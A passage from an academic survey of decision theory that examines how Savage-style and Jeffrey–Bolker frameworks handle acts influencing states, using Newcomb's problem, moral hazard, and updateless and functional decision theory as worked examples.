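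Someone who saw only the causal theorist's choice of boxes might not notice this. If utility is linear in money, taking both boxes has the higher expected utility for any fixed probability of "right" below 0.5005, the threshold that Lewis found for the prisoners. So the observer could describe her as thinking the being predicts no better than a coin toss. But when she takes both boxes, she also values the bet on "right" at $90, which implies a probability of 0.9, so no single probability fits both her choice of boxes and her valuation of the bet.

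We can't satisfy both camps by combining the two partitions, because each of the four combinations settles what the agent does. For example, if the box is full and the prediction is right, she takes one box. If it is full and the prediction is wrong, she takes both. Savage wanted states to leave no relevant aspect undescribed, but a state that describes both the contents of the box and the accuracy of the prediction leaves only one option open to her.

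The Stanford entry gives a reason for using the states "full" and "empty". It says that dominance settles a decision problem if it applies to any accurate representation of the problem, even if it doesn't apply to others. But the student's table was also accurate, and applying dominance to it gave the wrong answer. Restricting dominance to states that are causally independent of the choice would avoid that error and favour two-boxing, but an evidential theorist has no reason to accept the restriction.

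She has to be careful about what "right 90% of the time" means. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, repeat Isaac Levi's warning that the probability of an act given a prediction can differ from the probability of the prediction given the act. If 90% of people take one box, a being that always predicts one-boxing is right 90% of the time. But it fills the box for everyone, so even an evidential theorist should take both. "Right" and "wrong" are evidentially independent of the act only if the being is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both.

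### States that specify what each act would bring about

Schmidtz and Wright suggest another kind of state for the smoker who wonders whether a gene causes both smoking and cancer: "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer". Her decision whether to smoke doesn't influence which is true. She does better to smoke if smoking is harmless and not to smoke if it is deadly, so neither act dominates, and her choice depends on how probable she thinks each hypothesis is.

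They treat Newcomb's problem the same way. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, but only one if they couldn't rule such influence out. Let c be the probability that the contents depend causally on the choice. If they do, one-boxing is better by 900,000 − 101,000 = 799,000. If they don't, two-boxing is better by 1,000. So one-boxing has the higher expected utility if 799,000c > 1,000(1 − c), which means c is above 1 in 800. Nozick stipulates that c is zero, but some people who think of themselves as one-boxers may doubt this enough to put c above 1 in 800, and a causal decision theorist would advise them to take one box.

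Karni, an economist, generalizes this kind of state, building on work by Peter Fishburn and by David Schmeidler and Peter Wakker. Where Savage defines acts in terms of states, Karni starts with acts and outcomes and defines a state as a function that assigns an outcome to every act. The student then has four possible states. She passes either way, she fails either way, she passes only if she studies, or she passes only if she doesn't. Earlier she gave the first three probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so the fourth has probability 0. In the third state, studying is worth 1 to her and not studying is worth −2, so not studying no longer dominates, and Savage's axioms permit her to study.

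These states already include all the influence that her acts have, so she can't influence which state obtains. They are closely related to Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the two are the same if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would bring about. A dependency hypothesis is then a conjunction of statements of the form "if she were to do A, the outcome would be O", with one for each act.

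Lewis denied that there is always a fact about what an act would bring about. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. Gallow shows how this can cause trouble using a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false in every possible world, each has probability zero. The bet's expected utility is then zero, and an agent might as well accept it. Lewis avoided this problem by having his hypotheses specify the chance of each outcome under each act. Wherever the world is chancy, the economists' definition needs the same change, so that states assign lotteries to acts.

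In Newcomb's problem there are two acts and four outcomes, so there are 4² = 16 functions from acts to outcomes. Karni discards any state in which an act has an outcome that the agent thinks it can't have. One-boxing can't yield $1,000, for example. Four states are left:

| | Full either way | Empty either way | Full only if she takes one | Full only if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
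| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The first two columns are the "full" and "empty" columns of the original table. The last two have the same figures as "prediction right" and "prediction wrong". A causal decision theorist gives the last two probability zero, because the contents are already in the box. She gives the first two probabilities q and 1 − q, satisfies the axioms and takes both boxes.

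The evidential theorist also agrees that nothing she does now can change the contents. If the columns describe what her acts would bring about, she too has to give the last two probability zero. But she thinks "full either way" has probability 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. The problem had no causal dependence for the new states to remove, and the correlation between her act and the contents remains. The argument with Mix applies to the first two columns as before.

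She could instead choose whatever weights for the columns reproduce her conditional probabilities. This works even when the probability that the being is right depends on her choice. For example, if the being is right about 90% of people who take one box and 95% of people who take both, she can give the four columns weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 and 0. The box is then full with probability 0.90 if she takes one and 0.05 if she takes both, and Savage's formula ranks the two acts as she does. But the weights are not her opinions, since she does not think it 85% likely that the contents depend on what she takes.

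*States and Eventualities*, a working paper on the notion of a state, points out that axiomatic decision theory implicitly assumes that a state is independent of the process by which we observe preferences. This assumption fails in Newcomb's problem because we would observe the agent's preference by watching which boxes she takes, and the being has already predicted that choice.

### Four billion acts, two of them available

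Building causal influence into the states also makes the rectangular field assumption much more demanding. With 16 states and four outcomes, the agent has to rank 4¹⁶ = 4,294,967,296 acts, though she can perform only two of them. If she ignores the 12 impossible states, she still has to rank 4⁴ = 256 acts. If the only outcomes are also reduced to "full" and "empty", she has to rank 2⁴ = 16.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, object to this with an example that doesn't involve prediction. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Someone chooses an urn and a colour, draws one ball from that urn, and wins if it has that colour, so she has four possible bets. A state has to specify what she would draw from each urn, which gives four states and 16 functions from states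 to winning or losing. But she draws from only one urn, so she never learns which state obtained. Many people prefer either bet on the first urn to either bet on the second. To show that this violates P2, we have to ask them about the event "black from one urn and red from the other", which they will never observe. Gilboa and colleagues think it is reasonable to demand a complete ranking when the states are few and given in the problem, and much less reasonable when a theorist has constructed them.

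They add that the difficulty is worse when choices affect the world. An entrepreneur who starts a business in one industry never learns how she would have done in another, and the Newcomb agent can see what the opaque box holds but not what it would have held if she had chosen differently. Savage derives probabilities from bets, but a bet on "full either way" against "full only if she takes one" could never be settled. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020) respond in *States and Contingencies* by replacing states with "contingencies", which need not resolve all uncertainty, so that preferences about them remain observable at least in principle.

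Some of the extra acts are stranger than others. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, calls an act incoherent if in some state it has an outcome that none of the agent's real options has in that state. His example is a choice between owning and not owning a firm, where each option may yield $100 or nothing. This gives four states and 16 acts. One of the states is that both options yield nothing, and an act that pays $100 there contradicts the description of the state. Only four of the 16 acts are coherent, and neither of the constant acts is. By the same test, 4,096 of the 4.3 billion acts in Newcomb's problem are coherent. (In 12 of the 16 states the two real options have different outcomes, so a coherent act has two possibilities in each of those states and one in each of the rest.)

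Schipper considers restricting the theory to coherent acts, but finds that this leaves too few choices to reveal the agent's beliefs. He also considers keeping incoherent acts, because people do sign contradictory contracts and end up in court over them, but neither approach satisfies him. The restriction wouldn't help much in Newcomb's problem anyway, because it doesn't exclude Mix, which in each state gives the outcome of one of the two real options.

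Karni is more willing to allow imaginary acts. In the letter to Savage mentioned earlier, Aumann described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. If the states are "she lives" and "she dies", the constant act "she lives" has to leave her alive in the state where she is dead. If the states instead specify what would happen with and without the operation, the constant act is a treatment that would save her where the existing options fail. No such treatment exists, but the husband can imagine one. This is an advantage of Karni's states, and it answers one objection to the rectangular field assumption. But an evidential theorist still can't use these states to work out how likely the box is to be full if she chooses an act that the being's record doesn't cover.

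### Ranking policies before the prediction

We can also restore independence by moving the decision to an earlier time. Suppose the agent hears about the being on Monday, the being examines her and fills or doesn't fill the box on Tuesday, and she makes her choice on Wednesday. On Monday she adopts a policy of taking one box or both, and we assume for now that she will carry it out. The policy influences the prediction, so the causal and evidential probabilities agree. The box will be full with probability 0.9 if she adopts the one-box policy and 0.1 if she adopts the two-box policy. One-boxing is worth 900,000 on both theories, and two-boxing is worth 101,000.

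Savage's theorem applies here without any dispute about the states. We can take them to be "the being reads her correctly" and "the being misreads her", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The table is the same as for "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", but the states are now causally as well as evidentially independent of her options.

Then Wednesday comes. Suppose she adopted the one-boxing policy and so thinks it 90% likely that the box is full. The causal formula gives

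one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

both boxes: 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000

and a causal decision theorist now prefers to take both. She hasn't learned anything since Monday that she didn't expect to learn. Her preference has reversed because on Monday she could influence the contents of the box and on Wednesday she can't.

Whether an evidential theorist reverses too depends on how the being makes its prediction. If it used only the policy she had on Monday, and she remembers that policy, then her choice on Wednesday gives her no further evidence about the box. The probability that the box is full is 0.9 whichever she chooses, so she should take both. Eells reasoned the same way about the smoker who has noticed her craving. But if the being also foresees changes of mind, then taking both boxes is evidence that it foresaw her change of mind, and she should still take only one.

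If the predictor foresees changes of mind, an agent who adopts the one-boxing policy on Monday but is going to abandon it on Wednesday will probably find the box empty, so she needs some way to bind herself. A causal theorist who expects to take both boxes on Wednesday has an expected payoff of $101,000, and an enforceable contract to take only one would raise that to $900,000. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 for the contract on Monday, and then up to $1,000 on Wednesday to get out of it.

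An agent is dynamically consistent if, when everything goes as she expected, she still prefers to carry out the plan she preferred at the outset. If acts and states are independent, Savage's axioms make this easy to satisfy. By P2, her preferences given an event E don't depend on what her plan prescribes outside E, so if she learns E and adopts those preferences, she will want to do what her best plan prescribed. In the Monday problem, her plan also influences which event she will find herself in, and P2 doesn't guarantee that she will still want to follow it. To be dynamically consistent, the causal theorist would have to leave behind $1,000 that she is certain she could have at no cost.

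The Stanford entry explains why causal decision theorists don't accept that demand. It describes a common view that the principle of maximizing expected utility applies only to options an agent can adopt immediately, at will. On Monday she can train herself or sign a contract, but she can't yet take one box. On Wednesday she should judge the options she has then, and a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, has raised objections to the causal theory that rely on a different principle for sequences. The entry also distinguishes between judging an act given the agent's circumstances and judging it together with the mistakes that led to them. Someone who takes both boxes may have prepared badly for the problem, but given that she faces it now, taking both is rational.

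This position is consistent, but applying Savage's theorem on Monday then yields only a representation of the agent's ranking of policies. That ranking supports one-boxing on Wednesday only if she has some reason to keep it after losing the influence that justified it.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

Two proposals imply that she should keep it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Under this theory, an agent should find the policy with the highest expected utility by the probabilities she had before making any observations, then do whatever that policy prescribes for her situation. Functional decision theory, which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function. She should consider what would happen if that function had a different output wherever anything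 computes it. If the being predicts her by working through a copy of her reasoning, the function's output fixes both the prediction and the choice. She can then treat the prediction as depending on her decision, even though she doesn't cause the prediction, and take one box on Wednesday. Neither theory requires that she actually chose a policy on Monday.

A version with two transparent boxes separates these theories from causal and evidential decision theory. The being puts a million in the second box if it predicts that she will take only that box on seeing it full. Causal and evidential theorists who see the million take both boxes, since their choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Schmidtz and Wright would also switch to two-boxing if the opaque box became transparent. An updateless agent compares policies in advance. If she would take only the second box on seeing the million,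 and both on seeing that box empty, she can expect 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 900,100. If she would take both in either case, she can expect 101,000. She therefore takes only the second box when she sees the million, even though she can also see the $1,000 in the first.

The updateless agent will even hand over money when she knows that she will get nothing for it. In counterfactual mugging, a trustworthy being tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the being asks her for $100. If it lands heads, the being pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so she pays the $100 even after seeing the coin land tails.

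Critics think this is a mistake. The philosopher William MacAskill gave a harsher example in 2019, in which an agent has to take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if it predicted that she would take the right-hand one. She can see the bomb. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, so people disposed to take the left-hand box almost always find it safe and save $100. Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking it, although the bomb will kill her. Its defenders reply that an agent with this policy will almost certainly never see the bomb, so the expected loss from the policy is tiny. But the agent in the example does see it, and MacAskill thinks an adequate theory has to recommend a good choice in that situation too.

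It is also unclear what the functional theory recommends in many other cases. Applying it requires an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, and there is no agreed account of that. It also requires a criterion for when a being's method of prediction counts as computing the same function as the agent. Simulating her thoughts presumably counts, while looking up how people of her nationality usually choose presumably doesn't, so the theory advises her to take both boxes in the second case even if the two methods are equally accurate. Other methods fall between these two, resembling her reasoning more or less closely, and the theory needs a rule for where in that range its advice changes.

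## Savage-style theories in which acts change the probabilities of states

Economists often deal with dependence more directly, by keeping states such as "the firm makes a profit" and letting the agent's behaviour change their probabilities. They call such situations moral hazard, a term from insurance. Someone whose policy pays more than their house is worth has little reason to guard against fire, and may even start one. A manager's effort affects the chance of a profit, and how hard she works depends on how her pay varies with profit.

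The simplest formula for such cases gives each act A its own probability function:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(S) · u(A, S)

The student's probability of passing is then 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. The formula doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because P_A(S) can be either an evidential or a causal probability.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, thinks this is the most natural way to describe a decision, but doubts that anyone can derive it from preferences alone. He finds it surprising enough that preferences can yield one probability function and a utility function, and it would be far more surprising if they yielded a whole family of probability functions. The theories below attempt something close to that derivation, each by giving the agent more to rank or by weakening an axiom.

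### Drèze: contracts and hidden effort

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed a theory of moral hazard in 1961 and developed it in 1987. His agent simultaneously chooses an act in Savage's sense, such as a contract that pays her a specified amount in each state, and a strategy that influences the state, such as how hard to work. An observer sees only which contracts she prefers.

Drèze used a variant of Savage's framework by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which an act's outcome in a state can be a lottery with known chances. One of their axioms, "reversal of order", requires that the agent not care whether the lottery is drawn before or after she learns the state. Drèze's weaker axiom, as *Moral expectation with moral hazard* states it, requires only that she never strictly prefer the later draw.

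Suppose the manager can set the chance of a profit anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, with no disadvantage to herself. A fair coin will decide whether she gets $100 if the firm makes a profit or if it makes a loss. If someone tosses the coin before she acts, she can work towards whichever result pays, so she has a 3/4 chance of the money. If the toss comes after the firm's results, her chance is 1/2 whatever she does. She therefore prefers the early toss, while someone with no influence over profits would be indifferent.

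Drèze proved that an agent who satisfies the weakened axiom and the other usual ones has a utility function u and a set Π of probability functions such that she ranks acts by

V(f) = max over P in Π of Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

Each P in the set describes what she expects under some strategy, and she evaluates each contract using the strategy that suits it best.

Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, checks this formula against Savage's axioms. P4 holds, because the agent ranks events by the highest probability she can give them, whatever the prize. P3 can fail if she is able to make an event impossible. Suppose a manager's contract pays her $100 if her assistant is not promoted. She won't promote him, so she doesn't care whether the contract pays $50 or nothing if he is promoted.

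P2, the sure-thing principle, typically fails. In Baccelli's example, the manager decides whether her assistant is promoted, and she thinks a stranger at another firm has an even chance of promotion. She compares f with g, and then f′ with g′:

| | Both promoted | Only the stranger | Only the assistant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $50 | $0 | $40 | $30 |
| g | $0 | $50 | $40 | $30 |
| f′ | $50 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
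| g′ | $0 | $50 | $10 | $100 |

Under f she promotes the assistant and gets $50 or $40, an average of $45. Under g she doesn't, and gets $50 or $30, an average of $40. So she prefers f. Under f′ and g′ she does better not to promote him, which gives averages of $50 and $75, so she prefers g′. But the two comparisons differ only in what the acts pay if the stranger is not promoted, and within each comparison both acts pay the same in that case. Under P2 these shared payments shouldn't matter, but they do here because they affect whether she will promote the assistant.

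Joyce wrote that Savage's framework makes sense only when the probabilities of states don't depend on the agent's choice. Baccelli replies that this confuses the framework with the axioms. We can describe the manager's preferences as a ranking of functions from states to outcomes, and give axioms for that ranking, as long as P2 is not one of them. Drèze's formula values each act at its highest expected utility over a set of probability functions, while a well-known rule for cautious agents uses the lowest. An observer therefore can't tell from their preferences whether someone influences events or has no influence but assumes the most favorable probabilities for each act.

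### Karni: actions, bets and observations

Karni assumes that we can observe the agent's actions as well as her bets. *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World* (Karni 2005) drops states and still obtains unique probabilities that depend on the action. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008) adds information that arrives before the agent acts. For example, someone has a blood test, then chooses a diet and an insurance policy. The test result is an observation, the diet is an action, and the policy is a bet on "effects" such as having a heart attack. Like Savage's states, effects determine what a bet pays, but the agent can influence them.

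Karni's agent ranks plans that specify an action and a bet for every possible observation, including the case where no information arrives. The axioms imply that in this last case she values action a with bet b at

Σ π(θ | a) · u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)

where θ ranges over the effects. Her utility for money can depend on the effect, since money may be worth less to her when she is ill, and v(a) is the direct cost or benefit of the action.

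Karni keeps a version of the sure-thing principle, but applies it to observations instead of effects. If two plans prescribe the same action and bet after some observation, that shared part doesn't affect their ranking. Karni doesn't impose P3 and P4 on plans, because an observation changes how likely the effects are and therefore which action is best.

So the theory still makes an independence assumption, but now about the observations. Their probabilities don't depend on the action, because the agent makes each observation before she acts. In one of Karni's examples, a woman takes a genetic test for a mutation that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, then decides whether to have her ovaries removed. The operation lowers her risk of cancer but doesn't change the probability that she has the mutation.

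### Luce and Krantz: acts that exclude some states

In 1971 the mathematical psychologists Duncan Luce and David Krantz proposed a different change to Savage's theory. Someone who decides to fly can't have a car crash on the way, so Luce and Krantz defined each act only on the states compatible with it. They called such a partial function a conditional decision. The value of a conditional decision f_A, which is defined on the states in A, is an average over those states, weighted by their probabilities given A.

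The theorem also needs the agent to rank combinations of these decisions. If A and B don't overlap, f_A + g_B is the decision that has f's outcomes in A and g's in B, and

U(f_A + g_B) = P(A | A or B) · U(f_A) + P(B | A or B) · U(g_B)

It is hard to say what such a disjunctive decision is. In a 1981 review of theories of this kind, Fishburn imagines a man who will travel from New York to Boston by air or by bus. The combined decision is then "take this airline or that bus line", and P(A) is supposed to be a number between 0 and 1. It can't be the chance that he flies if left to choose, because the axioms imply that he prefers some flights to some buses and some buses to some flights, while P(A) is the same for every pair. Nor can it be the probability that some state relevant to flying obtains. That probability is 1, because the airline will be running late or on time even if he takes the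 bus.

Luce and Krantz preferred to imagine that an outside event, such as the result of a draw, decides whether the agent flies or takes the bus. P(A) is then the agent's probability for that event. This makes sense of the combined decision, but the draw is not part of the agent's actual choice and does not appear in the axioms.

Spohn objects to the conditional decisions themselves. If A is the set of states compatible with an act, it contains just the states in which the agent performs that act, so P(A) is the probability that she performs it. Spohn denies that a theory of choice should contain such probabilities. If we instead take A to be independent of her choice, there is no reason to define the act only on A, and f_A can mean at most the act f on the hypothesis that she has learned A. Spohn concludes that Luce and Krantz generalize Savage's treatment of utility, since they let an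 outcome's utility vary with the state, but not his treatment of probability.

### Can these theories express correlation without influence?

Drèze's formula can't represent a one-boxer if we treat the two rows of Newcomb's table as the contracts and "box full" and "box empty" as the states. Any probability function she could use to evaluate one-boxing is also available for two-boxing, and with the same function two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. So two-boxing has the higher maximum whatever is in the set Π. In the formula, the agent's strategy can influence the states, but her choice of contract can't be evidence about them.

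Karni's formula looks more accommodating because its algebra allows π(full | one box) to be 0.9 and π(full | both boxes) to be 0.1, if the possible observations have nothing to do with the box. But Karni interprets these probabilities as the agent's beliefs about "his ability to influence the likelihood of the effects", and the Newcomb agent has no such ability.

The theorem excludes those figures if she might observe what the box contains. Suppose a friend may look inside and report to her before she chooses. (Karni also requires a continuum of actions, such as hours of exercise, but we can ignore that here.) Let m be the probability that the report is "full", given that there is one. Since observations come before actions, m is the same whatever she plans to do. Under the theorem, her probability without a report is also the average of her probabilities after each possible report. That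 average is m × 1 + (1 − m) × 0 = m, whether she takes one box or both. With equal probabilities, and if neither action has any disutility of its own, she takes both boxes. An evidential theorist would deny that m is the same whatever she plans, because the being's prediction makes the report correlated with her plan.

Luce and Krantz's theory can express the correlation. Let A contain the states in which she takes one box and B those in which she takes both. Then P(full | A) is 0.9 and P(full | B) is 0.1, so she takes one box. But Spohn objects to this reading because it makes P(A) her probability of taking one box.

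### Different beliefs behind the same preferences

Even if an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, her preferences don't fully reveal her beliefs. Savage's probability function is unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, and the axioms don't guarantee that. Suppose an agent's preferences fit probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 for three states, with utility equal to money. They fit equally well if each state has probability 1/3 and we multiply the utility of money by 3/5 in the first state, 9/5 in the second and 3/5 in the third. The product of probability and utility is the same in every state, so every act has the same expected utility as before. P3 and P4 don't exclude the second description, since the agent still prefers more money in each state and has the same attitude to risk. (Probabilities in Jeffrey's theory are also not unique, but for a different reason.)

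In a survey of such state-dependent utility, Drèze and Rustichini accept that choices don't identify an agent's probabilities when she has no influence over the states. Drèze and Karni thought that influence would solve the problem. Suppose effort raises the chance of a profit from 0.4 to 0.6. If we multiply the probability of profit by 1.5, it becomes 0.6 without effort and 0.9 with it. The probability of a loss then falls from 0.6 to 0.4 without effort and from 0.4 to 0.1 with it. No single change to the utility of money after a loss can offset both reductions.

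This doesn't always work. In a counterexample from Baccelli's paper on moral hazard, the agent can influence all three states, but the first and third always have the same probability p. We can change the probabilities from p, 1 − 2p and p to p/2, 1 − 2p and 3p/2, and multiply the utilities in those states by 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively. For any p, the new probabilities still add up to 1 and every expected utility stays the same.

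Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows that preferences can also fail to reveal whether the agent thinks she has any influence. Drèze's formula assumes that effort costs the manager nothing. If effort is unpleasant, her utilities as well as her probabilities may depend on the contract:

V(f) = Σ P_f(s) · u_f(f(s))

If only the probabilities vary with the act, the agent generally violates Savage's axioms, as in the promotion example. But if the utilities vary too, the two effects can cancel out.

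Suppose a manager is indifferent between $25 and a $100 bonus for making a profit. She might value money linearly and think a profit has a 25% chance. Or her utility might be the square root of the amount of money, and she might think the bonus would lead her to work harder and raise the chance to 50%. The bonus then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, which is the utility of $25.

Baccelli's own example has three states and two acts:

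| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| g | 2 | 2 | 32 |

With linear utility and probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 for both acts,

f: 49/5 + 75/5 + 1/5 = 25

g: 2/5 + 6/5 + 32/5 = 8

These are the acts' certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that the agent likes exactly as much. Now give f the probabilities 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 with square-root utility, and give g the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2 with utility equal to the base-2 logarithm:

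f: (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, the square root of 25

g: 0 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3, the base-2 logarithm of 8

The certainty equivalents are again 25 and 8. The new probabilities make the better outcomes more likely, which alone would have raised the certainty equivalents to about 29.1 and 17, but the new utility functions bring them back down. Baccelli suggests reading this reduction as the cost of the agent's effort. To put the two acts on a common scale, we can add 20 to the first utility function and 5 to the second, which gives expected utilities of 25 and 8 without changing either certainty equivalent.

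The same construction works for any number of acts and states, so an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms while believing that the probabilities of the states depend on what she chooses. The cancellation has to be exact for every act, and Baccelli calls it exceptional, so it may seldom describe a real manager. But an observer can't rule it out by watching more choices between acts, because a description in which the agent thinks her acts and the states are independent predicts the same choices.

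Baccelli takes this observer's point of view, and notes that act-dependence raises different questions for someone deciding what to do. The manager doesn't need to work out from her own preferences whether she thinks effort matters. The result also doesn't help the one-boxer, because it redescribes only preferences that already obey Savage's axioms.

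## The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem: acts as propositions

The theories described so far separate acts from states, and then need an account of how one depends on the other. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) removes this division by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, about which the agent has both beliefs and preferences. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem. It doesn't assume that acts and states are independent, so someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem can satisfy all its axioms even if the states are "box full" and "box empty". Whether the theorem also gives her a reason to take one box depends on how desire relates to choice.

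### Preferring one piece of news to another

In this theory, a proposition is a set of possible worlds. "It will rain tomorrow" is the set of worlds in which it rains tomorrow, and "I take one box" is the set of worlds in which the agent takes one box. The second counts as an act only because the agent can make it true. A collection of propositions is a Boolean algebra if it contains every proposition formed from its members with "and", "or" and "not". It includes T, which is true in every world, and F, which is true in none.

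To prefer X to Y is to prefer learning that X is true to learning that Y is true. An agent can therefore prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, although she can't affect the weather. Jeffrey calls the measure of how welcome a proposition would be its desirability. If E₁, E₂, … are mutually exclusive propositions that cover all the possibilities, then

Des(X) = Σ P(Eᵢ | X) · Des(X & Eᵢ)

So the desirability of X is an average over the ways X might be true, weighted by how likely each is if X is true. If X is an act and the E's are states, this is the evidential formula.

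Savage counted a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp. How bad cramp would be depends on how likely she would then be to drown. In Jeffrey's theory we can keep dividing propositions like this forever, and none has to serve as a final outcome.

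Preferences between pieces of news don't always behave as one might expect. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, a later book chapter, gives the example of someone who prefers death to dishonour and intends to kill herself if she is dishonoured. Each cell shows a probability and a desirability:

| | Dishonoured today | Not dishonoured |
|---|---|---|
| Dead tomorrow | 0.33, 0 | 0.33, 1 |
| Alive tomorrow | 0.01, −100 | 0.33, 10 |

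The desirability of death is 0.5 and that of dishonour is about −2.9, so she would rather learn that she will be dead than that she will be dishonoured. Even so, she would rather learn that she will live than that she will avoid dishonour, since the desirability of living is about 6.8 and that of avoiding dishonour is 5.5. Learning that she will live is better news because it makes dishonour very unlikely, given what she intends to do.

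### The axioms

Bolker's axioms concern a ranking of all the propositions in the algebra except F.

Ordering says that the ranking is complete and transitive, as in Savage's P1.

Averaging says that a disjunction of two incompatible propositions lies between them. If X ≻ Y, then X ≻ (X or Y) ≻ Y, and if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, she is also indifferent between each of them and "X or Y". Someone who would rather visit Rome than Paris should find "Rome or Paris" better news than Paris and worse news than Rome. The formula has this consequence because, if w is P(X | X or Y), then

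Des(X or Y) = w · Des(X) + (1 − w) · Des(Y)

Averaging resembles the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom but is much weaker. That axiom covers mixtures of two options in any proportions, while in Jeffrey's theory the agent's beliefs fix the proportions. The Stanford encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* notes that averaging does not directly conflict with the preferences in Allais's example.

The averaging axiom also excludes propositions with zero probability. If Y were worse than X but had no chance of being true, "X or Y" would be exactly as welcome as X, but the axiom requires it to be worse. Bolker answers that the agent can leave such propositions out of the algebra.

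Continuity is a condition on infinite sequences of propositions. Suppose each proposition in a sequence implies the next, and let L be the proposition that at least one of them is true. If L ranks strictly between two other propositions, then so does every member of the sequence from some point on. A similar condition applies to sequences of ever more specific propositions.

The algebra must also be complete and atomless. Complete here means that it contains the disjunction of any set of its members, however large. Atomless means that we can split every proposition except F into two more specific ones. A series of coin tosses would let us do this, as in the defence of Savage's P6, because we can split any proposition by whether the next toss lands heads or tails.

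The remaining axiom, impartiality, is the hardest to defend. Suppose X, Y and Z are mutually incompatible, and the agent is indifferent between X and Y but not between X and Z. If she is also indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z", impartiality requires her to be indifferent between "X or W" and "Y or W" for every W incompatible with X and Y.

A raffle shows what this is for. Of 100 tickets, 20 are red, 40 are blue and 10 are gold. Red and blue tickets win nothing, and a gold ticket wins a holiday. Let the holiday have desirability 1 and winning nothing have desirability 0. Then

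Des(red or gold) = 10/30 = 1/3

Des(blue or gold) = 10/50 = 1/5

Red and blue are equally unwelcome, but "red or gold" is better news than "blue or gold" because it leaves a higher chance of gold. If there were only 20 blue tickets, the two disjunctions would be equally welcome. So we can test whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable by joining each to a third that is better or worse. Impartiality requires the result to be the same whichever such proposition we use. If "red or gold" and "blue or gold" are equally welcome, then "red or silver" and "blue or silver" must be too, where a silver ticket wins a dinner.

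Savage's P4 plays the same role for bets. It requires that the prizes not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. Broome observes that both axioms are awkward because the test shows equal probability only if the agent weights desirabilities by probabilities, which the theorem is supposed to establish. Jeffrey admitted as much: "The axiom is there because we need it."

Bolker (1998), in a talk titled *The Logic of Decision* like Jeffrey's book, explains exactly what the axiom adds. A ranking that averages corresponds to a function J(x, X) that increases with the number x and is additive, meaning that J(x, X or Y) = J(x, X) + J(x, Y) when X and Y are incompatible. The desirability of X is the value of x at which J(x, X) is zero. Impartiality holds exactly when we can write

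J(x, X) = x · P(X) − v(X)

which is a straight line in x with P(X) as its slope. Without impartiality the agent may still have averaging preferences, but they needn't come from a probability function. Bolker compares it to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". So although the agent no longer has to rank Savage's imaginary bets, she has to satisfy an axiom that does part of their work.

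### What Bolker proved

Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, proved the mathematical result behind the theorem, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, applied it to Jeffrey's theory. If a ranking satisfies the axioms, then there are a probability function P and a function v such that

X ≽ Y exactly when v(X)/P(X) ≥ v(Y)/P(Y)

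Like P, v is additive, but it can be negative. Desirability is the quotient v(X)/P(X), so v(X) is simply probability times desirability. The formula for disjunctions follows at once, because

Des(X or Y) = [v(X) + v(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)] = [P(X) · Des(X) + P(Y) · Des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The mathematics came first. Jeffrey wrote in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that Bolker's theorem predated the book and made it possible.

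### Why correlation causes no trouble

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the being is right 90% of the time either way. If desirability goes by money, her probabilities and desirabilities are:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.45, $1,000,000 | 0.05, $0 |
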